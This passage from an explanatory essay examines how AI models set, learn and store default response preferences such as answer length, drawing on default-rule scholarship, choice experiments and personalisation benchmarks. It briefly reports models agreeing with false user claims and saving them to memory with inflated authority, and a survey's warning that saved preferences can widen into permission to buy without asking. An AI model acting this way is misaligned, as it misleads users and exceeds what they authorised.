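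Sunstein developed the point about learning in a later book, where he conceded that active choice is probably best for music, food and other things where people benefit from variety. In *Affording Choice*, a review of that book, Doerfler replies that a default can include variety. A film service could apply a "diversity quotient" so that, say, two percent of its picks are contemporary Scandinavian films for a viewer who has never watched one. Doerfler also doubts that active choice teaches people much, because someone facing thousands of films is tired before they start and puts on something familiar, such as another Bond film.

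That second argument is plausible, but Doerfler supports it with examples rather than measurements. The first argument applies fairly easily to assistants. A programmer who only ever gets code without explanation will not discover that two lines of explanation would have saved her an hour, so an assistant could include them now and then.

### Learning from people who chose carefully

*Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz, 2014) makes the fullest case for personalising defaults from data. One of its examples is the law that divides the property of people who die without a will. Research it cites found that 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers, yet the law gives both the same default. The law could set different defaults for men and women, but a more precise default would copy the choices of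 people who wrote wills and had lived and shopped like the person who died.

Porat and Strahilevitz propose paying a million Americans, whom they call "guinea pigs", to study contract terms with plenty of information and time, then choose among them. Everyone else's default would be whatever the guinea pigs most like them had chosen. People could look at their own profile and correct it.

Porat and Strahilevitz's proposal separates two questions that assistant companies tend to answer with the same data: what informed people want, and which of those people a given user resembles. Ordinary behaviour can help answer the second question, but they want deliberate choices as evidence for the first. An assistant company could collect these by paying a few thousand users to read short and long answers to their own questions and say which they would have preferred. The study of 87 people comparing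 answers with and without memory was a small version of this.

### What a better guess is worth

A simple model shows how accurate a learned default has to be. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that the common default suits a user with probability p, and the learned default with probability q. When a default does not suit, a share s of users correct it, which costs them c, and the rest put up with it, which costs them m. The average cost of a mismatch is then

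L = s·c + (1 − s)·m

The learned default also has a cost k for each conversation, covering upkeep and lost privacy. The expected cost of the common default is (1 − p)·L, and that of the learned default is (1 − q)·L + k. The learned default therefore wins when

(q − p)·L > k

Let p = 0.6, q = 0.85 and s = 0.3. Let the effort of typing "shorter, please" be c = 1, and the harm from putting up with the wrong length, in wasted reading or a missed warning, be m = 5. Then L = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, and the gain from the learned default is 0.25 × 3.8 = 0.95. The default is worth having if the burden of upkeep and privacy loss on the user is less than 0.95 per conversation, which is slightly less than the effort of one correction.

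Active choice fits the same model. Suppose asking leads to the right length 95% of the time, and answering lowers the user's utility by 1.

| Approach | Chance that it suits | Expected cost of mismatch | Added cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common default | 0.60 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Asking every time | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Learned default | 0.85 | 0.57 | k | 0.57 + k |

With these numbers, even asking every time is better than using the common default, and the learned default is better than asking if k is below 0.62. The company could also ask once and remember the answer. The user would then answer one question for many conversations, but k would apply again because the answer is remembered.

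Users who don't correct a bad default account for 3.5 of the 3.8 in L. If 90% of users corrected it instead of 30%, L would fall to 1.4 and the gain from learning would fall to 0.35. A company can therefore get part of the benefit of personalisation without memory by making corrections easier, for instance with a "shorter" button under each answer.

The hardest number to estimate is k, which depends on how much of the user's conversations the company keeps.

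### Preferences that change

The model treats q as fixed, but a stored preference gets less accurate with age. Suppose that 5% of preferences change each month and that a changed preference never matches the stored one. After t months, the learned default suits with probability

q(t) = 0.85 × 0.95^t

This gives 0.73 after three months, 0.62 after six and 0.59 after seven. After about seven months, the learned default does worse than the common one, even if keeping it has no downside. If k is 0.4, the learned default stops being worthwhile during the fourth month.

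The assumption is harsh, because some people change back, and some wrong guesses become right by luck. It still supports using reverting defaults, which expire after some time. Goldstein and colleagues admit that these may annoy some customers, but think they can usefully get people to explore alternatives they might otherwise never find. An assistant could sensibly restart the expiry period whenever the user gives new evidence. If the programmer asks for bare code again in the fifth month, the assistant has no reason to drop her preference then.

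Scholars disagree about how fast preferences change. Sunstein remarked that the best default for a person may differ from year to year, and in principle from hour to hour. Porat and Strahilevitz doubt this because they think choices about defaults depend partly on values and personality, which are quite stable in adults. In one study they cite, people's scores on five broad personality traits at ages 33 and 42 correlated at an average of 0.85 for men and 0.78 for women. Stability is much lower over several decades, with some studies finding correlations between 0.20 and 0.38. For people who do change, perhaps after a divorce or bankruptcy, Porat and Strahilevitz would make personalisation itself a default, so that anyone could refuse it and return to the common terms.

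People's everyday preferences can change while their personality stays stable. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated these on a seven-point scale before and after the event. In 17.5% of 470 events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six ratings changed by at least three points.

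This large two-week shift probably overstates how changeable people are, because participants picked the preferences they thought most likely to change, and the count doesn't correct for ratings that fluctuate without any event. The surveys covered tastes such as food, daily rhythms and work style, not answer length, so the 5% a month in the illustration is still a guess.

The study suggests that change comes in bursts. If so, news of a new job or a baby is a better reason to check a stored preference than a fixed monthly schedule. By Li and colleagues' measure, however, more than four in five events did not bring about such a change, so an assistant that dropped a preference whenever a user mentioned some news would usually be wrong. It would do better to keep the preference, treat it as less certain and ask the user whether it still applies.

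### Why conversation is weaker evidence than a menu

A passenger who clicks on an aisle seat has also seen the window seats, so the choice is evidence of a preference. Someone reading an assistant's answer sees only that answer, so reading it without complaint doesn't show that they prefer it to a shorter one. If they do complain that it was too long, the assistant still doesn't learn how much shorter it should have been.

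Users express most preferences to an assistant less directly than through a complaint. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tests how well models follow preferences over long histories, distinguishes preferences stated directly from those mentioned in another context, expressed through style, or conveyed in feedback on an experience. Only a direct statement is nearly as clear as a click on a seat map. For example, a user who writes "that last explanation lost me" may want a shorter explanation, a simpler one or a longer one.

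*UserToolBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which the model never sees the user's profile and has to infer it from past behaviour. According to the paper, the model must tell lasting preferences from incidental details, notice when a newer interaction overrides an older one, and stay uncertain when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. A stored note such as "wants code without explanation" fails the last requirement because it doesn't record whether it came from one remark or thirty.

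One remedy is to wait for repeated evidence before setting a default. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) builds its benchmark from more than a million social-media actions by 200 synthetic users, each resampled from the pooled activity of about ten real people. It infers possible preferences from these noisy actions, checks them against repeated evidence and discards the weak ones. The same rule would stop an assistant from building a default on one bad-tempered message. But the signal assistants receive most often is silence, and repetition strengthens a conclusion only if each new signal adds information.

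### What ten silences are worth

Suppose that an assistant gives long answers, and that 60% of users like them. Of the users who don't, 70% never object to anything and the other 30% object the first time. A user has now received ten long answers without a word of complaint. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user likes long answers is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.68

Some users who dislike long answers object to the first one, and others never object. If a user doesn't object to the first long answer, they either don't mind long answers or dislike them but never say so. Nine more long answers without an objection don't help the assistant tell which, because both kinds of user would stay silent.

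A careless system might treat each silence as a separate piece of evidence, with a fresh 70% chance that an unhappy user would keep quiet. Ten silences in a row from such a user would then be very unlikely (0.7^10 is about 0.028), and the formula would give

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.028) = 0.98

Both calculations use the same ten conversations, but one system ends up almost certain and the other barely moves from its starting guess. Real users fall between these two cases, since a person who normally keeps quiet may object on a busy day.

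People often do nothing even when acting would take almost no effort. Sunstein cites a television study in which a 10% increase in a programme's popularity raised the audience of the next programme on the same channel by two to three percent, although viewers only had to press a button to leave. A broadcaster that counted everyone watching the second programme as a fan would overestimate how many fans it had.

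### How a default confirms itself

An assistant that counts silence as approval can get stuck on a poorly supported default. Suppose it infers from thin evidence that a user likes long answers, and starts sending them. When it next reviews past conversations, it finds ten more long answers that the user didn't complain about, and becomes more confident. Because it never sends this user a short answer, it never learns how the user would react to one.

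Retirement savings offer good data on how far defaults distort people's choices. *How to choose a default* (Beshears, Mason and Benartzi, 2022) uses the term "latent choice" for what a person would pick with no default. In its main experiment, about 12,000 employees joining a retirement plan used a website to set the percentage of their salary they would save. The website randomly showed some of them a default of 7%, some a default of 10% and some an empty box, and the percentages entered in the empty box showed the spread of latent choices.

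Beshears and colleagues then modelled the default as a point that attracts nearby choices. A default D can influence someone with latent choice L only if the two are within a distance R of each other:

probability of influence = (1 − A) × (1 − |D − L| / R)

The term A accounts for people's liking for round numbers and their resistance to leaving them. It is F for multiples of five and zero for other rates. A person who is influenced ends up at (1 − W)·L + W·D, rounded to a whole percentage. The values that best fitted three experiments were R = 1.5, F = 0.3 and W = 0.7.

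Suppose an employee who would have chosen 6% sees a default of 7%. The probability that the default influences her is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. If it does, she moves to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7, which rounds to 7. A third of the people who wanted 6% therefore appear in the records as choosing 7%. The default doesn't affect someone who wanted 10%, because 10% is out of range. An employer who later used these records to set each person's default would copy part of the old default into the new one.

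If answer length works the same way, conversation logs will show large mismatches but not small ones. A user who wanted two sentences and got six paragraphs will complain, but one who wanted four paragraphs will just read the six, and the system will count the answer as a success. The range of undetected mismatches could be wider than in the savings experiment, since people probably watch their salary more closely than the length of an answer.

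An assistant could address this by randomising defaults for a single user, occasionally sending a short answer to someone whose profile favours long ones. In the example above, suppose that 30% of the people who like long answers would object to a short one. About one in five of the users who had been silent so far would then ask for more, which would confirm that they like long answers. If a user is silent about the short answer as well, the probability that they like long answers falls from 0.68 back to 0.6, because accepting both lengths gives the assistant no information about which one they prefer.

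Most users are silent, so the assistant has to ask them what they prefer. Using the earlier numbers, a silent user has a 32% chance of putting up with answers they dislike, with a loss of 5 each time, so the expected loss is about 1.6 per conversation. If answering a question is a loss of 1, asking would be worthwhile within the first conversation, provided that users know what they want. Showing two versions of the same answer would probably work better than asking "short or long?", because users would then be choosing from something like a menu.

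*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested models on three tasks in which they had to discover a user's unstated preferences through conversation. They generally could, although success varied a great deal with the task. GPT-4o played the user, so the tests did not measure whether real people would tire of the questions.

Legal scholars' proposals also help here. The guinea pigs in Porat and Strahilevitz's proposal choose deliberately, so their choices do not simply repeat a company's earlier default. Doerfler proposed the diversity quotient for the viewer's benefit, but it would also inform the film service by showing it what a viewer does with a Scandinavian film.

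### How well models infer preferences from a history

Researchers usually measure this by giving a model a long record of one user's conversations and asking it to pick or write the response that user would prefer. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 were right only 40% to 55% of the time when the preferences were implicit. Across all the models tested, accuracy was lower for preferences that went against stereotype and for preferences that changed. The lower accuracy on unstereotypical preferences suggests that models fill gaps in the record with what similar people usually want. A company might then believe it had set a persistent default from the programmer's own behaviour when it had set a smart default from her occupation.

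*CUPID* (2025) asked models to infer the preference relevant to a new request from earlier sessions. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of inferred details that were correct (precision) with the share of true details the model found. No model passed 60%, and most were below 50%. Even when models received only the relevant sessions, precision stayed under 70%, so they were still adding details that did not belong. In some cases they inferred what the request itself made obvious and ignored the history.

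Both benchmarks predate the current models. *AlpsBench* (2026), which draws on real conversations between people and language models, reports that models have similar trouble with implicit information and with preferences that change over time.

Li and colleagues built the most detailed test of changing preferences, a benchmark developed alongside their surveys, in a version dated November 2026. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations averaging about 4,300 turns. One user likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers with questions. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose among five responses. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference.

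Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Scores could fall this low because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, which removed any question that could be answered from the responses alone. A looser filter raised the average score by about 12 points. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would be wrong in daily use, and comparisons within the test are more informative.

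All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though by only 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated response 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Li and colleagues stress this failure to update, but the gap is small compared with how poorly the models did on unchanged preferences, so most of the difficulty was in working out what the user wanted in the first place.

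A smaller experiment with newer models separates the problem of updating a preference from that of finding the evidence in a long history. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Li and colleagues then removed everything except the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. The scores did not improve (27.0% and 58.0%), so the models had not simply missed the evidence in a long text. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

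Memory tools did not help either. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history but 42.2% with ten turns selected by keyword search. Someone who announces a promotion does not mention how they like their answers, so a search for that preference misses the announcement. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 21.5% and 42.0% when they first wrote notes on the relevant conversations and then answered from the notes, even though they were told to record changed preferences. Both did better when they read the conversations directly. Assistants that rewrite a user's profile in the background also work from condensed text and may lose the same clues.

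In *CUPID*, by contrast, most models did best on changing preferences, which its researchers had expected to be the hardest. They did worse when a user wanted different things in different contexts. The two benchmarks' results may be compatible if the changes were easier to see in *CUPID*'s histories, since even one explicit sentence made a large difference in the other benchmark.

Most of these tests use simulated users, which limits what they can show. *UserToolBench* warns that synthetic dialogue may not match the way real people hesitate, drift off topic or express what they want. The life events in the benchmark by Li and colleagues also point to one correct new preference. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three human readers picked the intended answer in 86.7% of 60 cases. But 59% of the questions concern preferences that had changed, whereas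 most events in the human survey changed preferences little. A model tuned to score well on such questions might learn to infer changed preferences too often, for example after every promotion.

For now, a plain statement from the user is the most reliable evidence of a change. If the programmer takes up Rust and writes "I'm new to this, so explain the code from now on", the assistant has little to infer. If she only mentions that she is learning Rust, it has good reason to ask whether she still wants code without explanations.

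## Defaults that change during a conversation

A programmer who mentions that she is learning Rust may want more explanation in the next answer, even if she won't want it next month. An adaptive default is an adjustment of this kind, which an assistant can make without a profile because the clue is already in the conversation.

### The most probable next option

In an online shop, as Smith and colleagues put it, an adaptive default is the seller's best guess at the customer's next choice, given the choices so far. If c₁ to cₖ₋₁ are the customer's earlier choices, the default for choice k is

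dₖ = the option o with the highest P(o | c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

The seller can estimate this probability from earlier customers who made the same choices. Suppose a carmaker has records of 1,000 buyers, of whom 250 took a sporty steering wheel. The standard wheel is then the better single default for all buyers. But 200 of the buyers chose a powerful engine, and 130 of those took the sporty wheel, so the site selects the sporty wheel for a new buyer who picks that engine. If she keeps it, the site also selects sports seats, because 78 of those 130 buyers chose them. If she switches to the standard wheel, the site selects ordinary seats, because only 14 of the other 70 buyers with that engine chose sports seats.

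Ten steps with three options each allow 59,049 different sequences, so after a few steps a seller has records of hardly any earlier buyers who made exactly the same choices. The seller can instead ask a broad question first and use the answer to set later defaults. Goldstein and colleagues report that several carmakers were testing sites that first asked whether the buyer wanted a sports, comfort or business configuration. Dell set several later defaults from the customer's choice of protection package, which spared price-sensitive customers a high opening price and business customers a series of upgrades.

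The formula gives every earlier choice the same weight, although experiments suggest that options the buyer looked for should be weighted differently from those the buyer left selected.

### What an early default does to later choices

*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments in which Americans made two choices in a row. The researchers randomly varied whether the first choice had a default, and a control group made the second choice first. The defaults were fixed rather than adaptive, but the results show how accepting a default affects what people choose next.

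In the first experiment, 2,391 people chose between a three-star and a four-star hotel in Toronto, then did the same for Montreal, where the four-star hotel cost $30 more. The gap in Toronto had been $5 for some people, which made $30 look like a lot, and $150 for others, which made it look like a bargain. In the second experiment, 1,589 people chose a hotel and then a rental car. In the third, 1,566 people chose the frame of a sofa and then its fabric.

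| First choice | Expensive option in the second choice | First choice had no default | First choice had a default | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto hotel, $5 gap | Four-star Montreal hotel | 38.2% | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| Toronto hotel, $150 gap | Four-star Montreal hotel | 66.7% | 61.0% | 45.6% |
| Hotel | Luxury car | 45.1% | 33.3% | 31.6% |
| Sofa frame | Microfibre fabric | 77.1% | 68.9% | 75.9% |

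In the hotel experiment, the default roughly halved the influence of the Toronto prices, from a difference of 28.5 points to 15.6. In the car experiment, choosing the better hotel made people more inclined to take the luxury car, but making that hotel the default removed nearly all of this effect. None of the defaults significantly changed the first choice, so the differences came from how people had made that choice.

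Donkers and colleagues attribute this to how much thought people give a choice. People partly infer what they want from what they choose. Someone who deliberately books the better hotel may conclude that quality matters on this trip and rent the better car, but someone who leaves the better hotel selected by default has thought less about it and has less reason to conclude that. This explanation fits the pattern of choices, but that pattern is the only evidence for it, because the amount of thought was not measured.

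The researchers also ran a 49-week field study on a premium carmaker's website, comparing 1,123 cars that customers configured under one of four sets of defaults with 7,485 configured without any. The most luxurious set raised spending on the parts with defaults by €1,202 per car, but lowered it on the other parts by €640. A more modest set raised both, by €627 and €394, and so earned the company more. The researchers assigned the four sets at random, but customers had volunteered for the test version of the site, so the comparison with the ordinary site is less reliable.

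The researchers used these data to estimate how choosing an expensive option affects the appeal of expensive options in the buyer's next choice. The estimate was 0.083 (more appealing) when the earlier choice had no default and −0.224 (less appealing) when the buyer had accepted a default. The researchers suspect that budgets explain the reversal. The site always displayed the running total, so buyers who had kept an expensive default could see that they needed to save elsewhere.

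In the car experiment, 47.9% of the people who had picked the better hotel without a default went on to take the luxury car, compared with 35.8% of those who had accepted the hotel as a default. A site that learned from the first group would overestimate the second group's interest by about 12 percentage points. It should therefore record whether a customer chose an option or accepted it as a default, because a buyer who has clicked "next" through five preselected parts has revealed very little about which sixth part they would prefer.

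### From a configurator to a conversation

Suppose the programmer asks why Rust's borrow checker, which enforces rules about how a program uses memory, rejects her function. She uses the term correctly, so the assistant may skip the basics. She then writes "still broken" twice, which may mean she is annoyed and wants the fix before the explanation. If she asks for numbered steps, the assistant may number the steps in its next answer too. Nobody has to program these adjustments, because her earlier messages are part of the context.

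The assistant keeps two of the configurator's advantages. The first is that a user can correct it quickly, by typing "explain that more slowly" and getting a new answer in seconds. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with assistants that run commands and edit files. That figure probably overstates how often users would correct a misjudged style, because a failed command is easier to notice than an explanation pitched at the wrong level.

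Corrections don't always work. In one case from *Seq@K* (2026), GPT-5.2 was acting as a strength coach for women and was supposed to turn away a man, giving his gender as the reason. Instead, it gave the reason that he played on a men's netball team. It reworded the refusal after feedback, but didn't give the required reason in any of five attempts.

The other advantage is that the assistant needs no stored record of the preference. The company may keep the transcript, but the adjustment ends with the conversation, so a mistaken one doesn't affect later conversations.

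A conversation also lacks the configurator's menu with one option already selected, because answers can vary in length, tone, order and technical level in too many combinations to list. It has no step where the user chooses a technical level, either. If the programmer reads an expert-level answer and moves on, her silence is as weak a sign of approval as it was for answer length.

A user may not know that the assistant has adjusted its answers to her apparent expertise. If a Rust beginner pastes in a colleague's polished code and gets an answer pitched at the colleague's level, she may conclude that Rust is difficult. She can change the setting only if she knows it exists. The assistant could tell her in half a sentence, such as "I've skipped the basics, since you seem to know Rust".

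### How long a preference lasts within a conversation

An assistant also has to retain an adjustment until the user needs it. Researchers mostly test this with stated preferences, because it is easier to judge whether a model has followed them.

Older models often failed to apply preferences stated earlier in a conversation. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave models a preference such as "I don't like jazz", inserted unrelated conversation, and then asked a question such as what to do in New Orleans. Accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns, and most models were below 10% after ten. On restaurant questions after ten turns, adding a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised accuracy from 50% to 98% for OpenAI's o1-preview and from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models could still find the preference in the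 conversation but often didn't apply it without the reminder. After 300 turns, o1-preview still reached 98% with the reminder, but Gemini reached only 5%.

Most newer models keep following a stated rule much more reliably. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models standing rules, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked questions that invited longer answers. A model succeeded only if it followed the rule and answered the question. The average success rate was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time. In a further test of the other six models on rules about numbers, format and logic, the rate was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50.

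Models could usually restate the rules they broke. Zhu and Yuan tested this in a separate copy of the conversation, and the models restated the rule for 70 of the 79 failures in the main test. The gap between restating and obeying was clearest for rules about numbers. At turn 50 the models could restate all of these rules but obeyed only 79.2%, and every failure involved counting something within the answer. A model may therefore be able to repeat a 100-word limit on its answers and still exceed it.

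An assistant's performance can even improve as a conversation gets longer. *PASK* (2026), which tests assistants that offer help before anyone asks, found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6 in the first four turns and 89.2 in turns nine to twelve. Smaller models were more likely to drift over conversations of up to 60 turns.

Assistants follow hints less reliably than explicit rules, and an adaptive default depends mostly on hints. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell as preferences became less explicit and as the history grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. With the length held at 142,000 tokens, scores fell further when more of the unrelated text came after the hints, so the distance between a hint and the question matters as well as the total length.

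One remedy is to remind the model of the rule before each answer, which recovered 62% of the lost compliance in Zhu and Yuan's tests. But when the user had changed the rule and the reminder still contained the old version, models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases. Updating the reminder reduced that to zero.

Mentioning an old preference can mislead a weak model, even when the text says the preference is out of date. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user who once preferred visual learning switches to reading. When a sentence describing "visual" as an earlier choice was moved closer to the final question, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it.

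### When to save an adjustment

When the conversation ends, the product can drop the adjustment or save it. If it saves an adjustment that the model inferred, the adaptive default becomes a persistent one. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, reports that systems usually discard short-term memory after the task but may move significant parts of it into long-term storage. It is difficult to decide which parts are significant.

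If the programmer writes "from now on", she has given an instruction and the product should save it. If she only writes "shorter, please", she may always like short answers or may have a train to catch. Suppose that 30% of users have a lasting preference for short answers and ask for them in 80% of conversations, while everyone else asks only when in a hurry, in 20% of conversations. After a conversation in which she asks, the probability that her preference is lasting is

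0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The chance that she will want short answers next time is then 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2, or about 58%, up from 38% before she asked but still close to even. If she asks again in a second conversation, the chance rises to 72%. Five more requests on the first evening would leave the chance at 58%, because the same train journey could explain all of them.

These numbers are invented, but based on them, the assistant should wait for a second conversation before saving the default. If it saved earlier, she would also have no reason to ask for short answers the second time, and the assistant could mistake her silence for confirmation. The assistant could instead ask at the end of the first conversation whether to keep answers this short in future.

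Existing systems respond to other things, such as wording. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in two agent programs that write their own notes. Users made claims that the agent should have doubted, and the researchers checked what it saved. In one of the programs, Hermes-Agent, the models saved 74% of claims that users presented as a note they had written, 57% of those presented as a procedure for future tasks, and 23% of those presented as a passing opinion. Spreading the claim over several turns hardly affected how often the models saved it. In 38.8% of runs across both programs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. If the same happens with style preferences, an agent could easily save "shorter, please" as "always wants short answers".

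A claim also becomes harder to correct once the agent has saved it in a note. Mao and colleagues tested one model in Hermes-Agent and measured how often later answers in the same field still relied on the claim. The rate fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note.

In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews each session when it ends and notes what the user prefers, where that applies and how to satisfy it. Whether memory helps depends on the quality of these notes. Memory at first lowered the success rate of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, by 1.03%. The researchers then trained the model to write notes that covered every message in which a simulated user had insisted on a preference, without inventing preferences, and memory raised its success rate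 by 3.43%. In a study with 19 real people, participants found that the assistant had trouble carrying preferences from one kind of task to another.

Where a preference applies is therefore as important as what it is. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users based on television characters and gave each of them 14 preferences about matters such as how much an assistant explains and when it asks for confirmation. Of the 56 preferences, 18 differed between work and personal life. An assistant that learned these preferences at work and saved them without recording that context would get about a third of them wrong at home. Even when the models had the right preference available, they sometimes kept to their usual behaviour.

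An assistant also needs to know whether a saved preference still holds. The memory system in *HabitusMem* (2026) records this along with the preference itself and where it applies. It marks preferences as withdrawn but keeps them, so that the assistant can recognise an old preference in new words and avoid acting on it. If the system deleted the preference, the assistant might infer it again from the same conversations.

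*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, warns that saved preferences can gradually widen in scope. For example, a preference for fast checkout can turn into permission to buy without asking. The survey also criticises benchmarks for rewarding models when they follow preferences but never when they correctly drop one. *PersonaMem-v3*, published two months later, tests whether models let short-term preferences expire. The best system, GPT-5.5 with written memory, scored 79.9% but used the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases.

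### Who is to blame when the guess is wrong

Smith and colleagues, who raised the question of blame for smart and adaptive defaults, conclude that companies can't simply blame customers for mistakes that result from the companies' defaults. They hold companies responsible for neglecting defaults through incompetence and for misusing them. This leaves open who is responsible when a company makes a careful guess and is wrong.

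The case for blaming the customer is strongest in the configurator, because the buyer sees the sporty wheel on the screen, can compare it with the others, and confirms the whole order before paying. But even then, the experiments by Donkers and colleagues weaken the company's defence. If people think less about an option because it is the default, accepting it is poor evidence that they wanted it.

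A user in a conversation bears less responsibility, because she may not know that the assistant has guessed anything. She knows her own needs better than the company does and can correct an obviously overlong answer in a few words, but a beginner can't ask for a warning she has never heard of. The company chose to let the assistant leave things out based on a guess, so it should make sure that the assistant keeps warnings even when it cuts the explanation.

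If a user stated her preference and the model could repeat it but didn't follow it, the company is plainly at fault. The company is also more to blame if it saves a guess about her preference. A user who gets a curt answer a minute after writing "shorter, please" can see the connection. If she gets one in June because of something she wrote in March, she probably can't, and only the company has the record that would explain it.

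## Learned preferences applied where they do not belong

An assistant stores facts about a user as sentences, and any sentence in the context can affect any part of the answer. A note that a user writes software for a living may help when she asks about file formats, but it can also turn an answer about how vaccines work into a long comparison with antivirus software. An airline, by contrast, keeps a passenger's preference for aisle seats in one field of a booking record that only the seat-selection page uses, so an error there affects the seat but not the meal or the fare.

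Because of this wider scope, small error rates add up. Suppose that a profile contains n facts with no bearing on the question, and that the model wrongly uses each of them with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that at least one affects the answer is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If e = 0.02, the chance of at least one error is 18% with ten such facts and 87% with a hundred. These numbers are invented, and real errors are probably not independent. But the more an assistant stores, the better it has to be at leaving out facts that don't apply, whereas an airline can add fields to its booking record without affecting anyone's seat.

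### Tests of restraint

Over-personalisation means using information about a user where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or makes the answer worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with 1,700 questions about 20 people with long conversation histories. Some questions are unrelated to the person's interests, and some only seem related. Others test whether the assistant will agree with a false statement, a false memory or a one-sided moral claim. The largest group checks for repetition, where an assistant gives nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps returning to the same hobby.

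The researchers scored repetition as 1 minus the average similarity between the answers' embeddings, and had a language model score the other answers. They tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. GPT-4o-mini averaged 83.1 out of 100 without memory and between 40.5 and 56.0 with it. Across all combinations of model and memory system, memory lowered the score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

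Part of that drop comes from the comparison itself. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini could not bring up the user's hobbies, so it scored 99.9 on the unrelated questions. The results on false statements are more informative, because a model can agree with those with or without memory. On these, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81.0 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it.

Hu and colleagues found two causes. The memory systems nearly always returned something, even when nothing they had stored was relevant. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention per token as the question. (Attention is the weight a model puts on each piece of text as it writes.) Systems with better recall did not necessarily do better on *OP-Bench*. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MemOS scored 77.9 on a separate recall test, compared with 48.7 for a simple search, but scored 41.9 on *OP-Bench*,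 compared with 56.0 for the simple search. Another system, Mem0, scored only 6.1 for recall and also did worse than the simple search on *OP-Bench*, at 46.3.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs a question with stored preferences, and the model has to decide what role each preference should play. If a user who likes strong rhythms asks for music to fall asleep to, the model should ignore the preference. In other cases, the model should use the preference alongside general suggestions or base the answer mainly on it.

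When a question came with one preference, human annotators chose the right role for it 95% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 66% of the time, GPT-4.1 53%, GPT-5 51% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 38%, although the prompt included an instruction to consider whether each preference applied. The models did worst on preferences they should have ignored, getting 6% to 38% right, compared with 86% for people. When a question came with several preferences, people got the whole set right 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time.

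When the models wrote full answers, they most often went wrong by limiting the answer to what the user already liked, or by adding tailored suggestions to general ones when the user needed only one kind. They rarely left out a preference that mattered. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored 12% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 38%, which fits that conclusion, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, scored lowest at 6%. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

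*PersonaMem-v3* tests newer models on five kinds of restraint, giving them either a user's full history or a written memory condensed from it. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, written memory | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, written memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question without personal details | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
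| Avoid mentioning a sensitive event, such as a divorce | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Hold back where personal details have become unwelcome | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| Stop returning to one preference in chat | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 |
| Stop returning to one preference in a feed | 76.0 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 |

Condensing the history lowered four of GPT-5.5's five scores and raised all of Gemini's, so the effect of a memory format depends on the model that uses it. Both versions contain information about the user, so the table does not show how much having any memory lowers scores. Sensitive events were the hardest task for both models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on that task, 77.3, when it searched the user's files itself.

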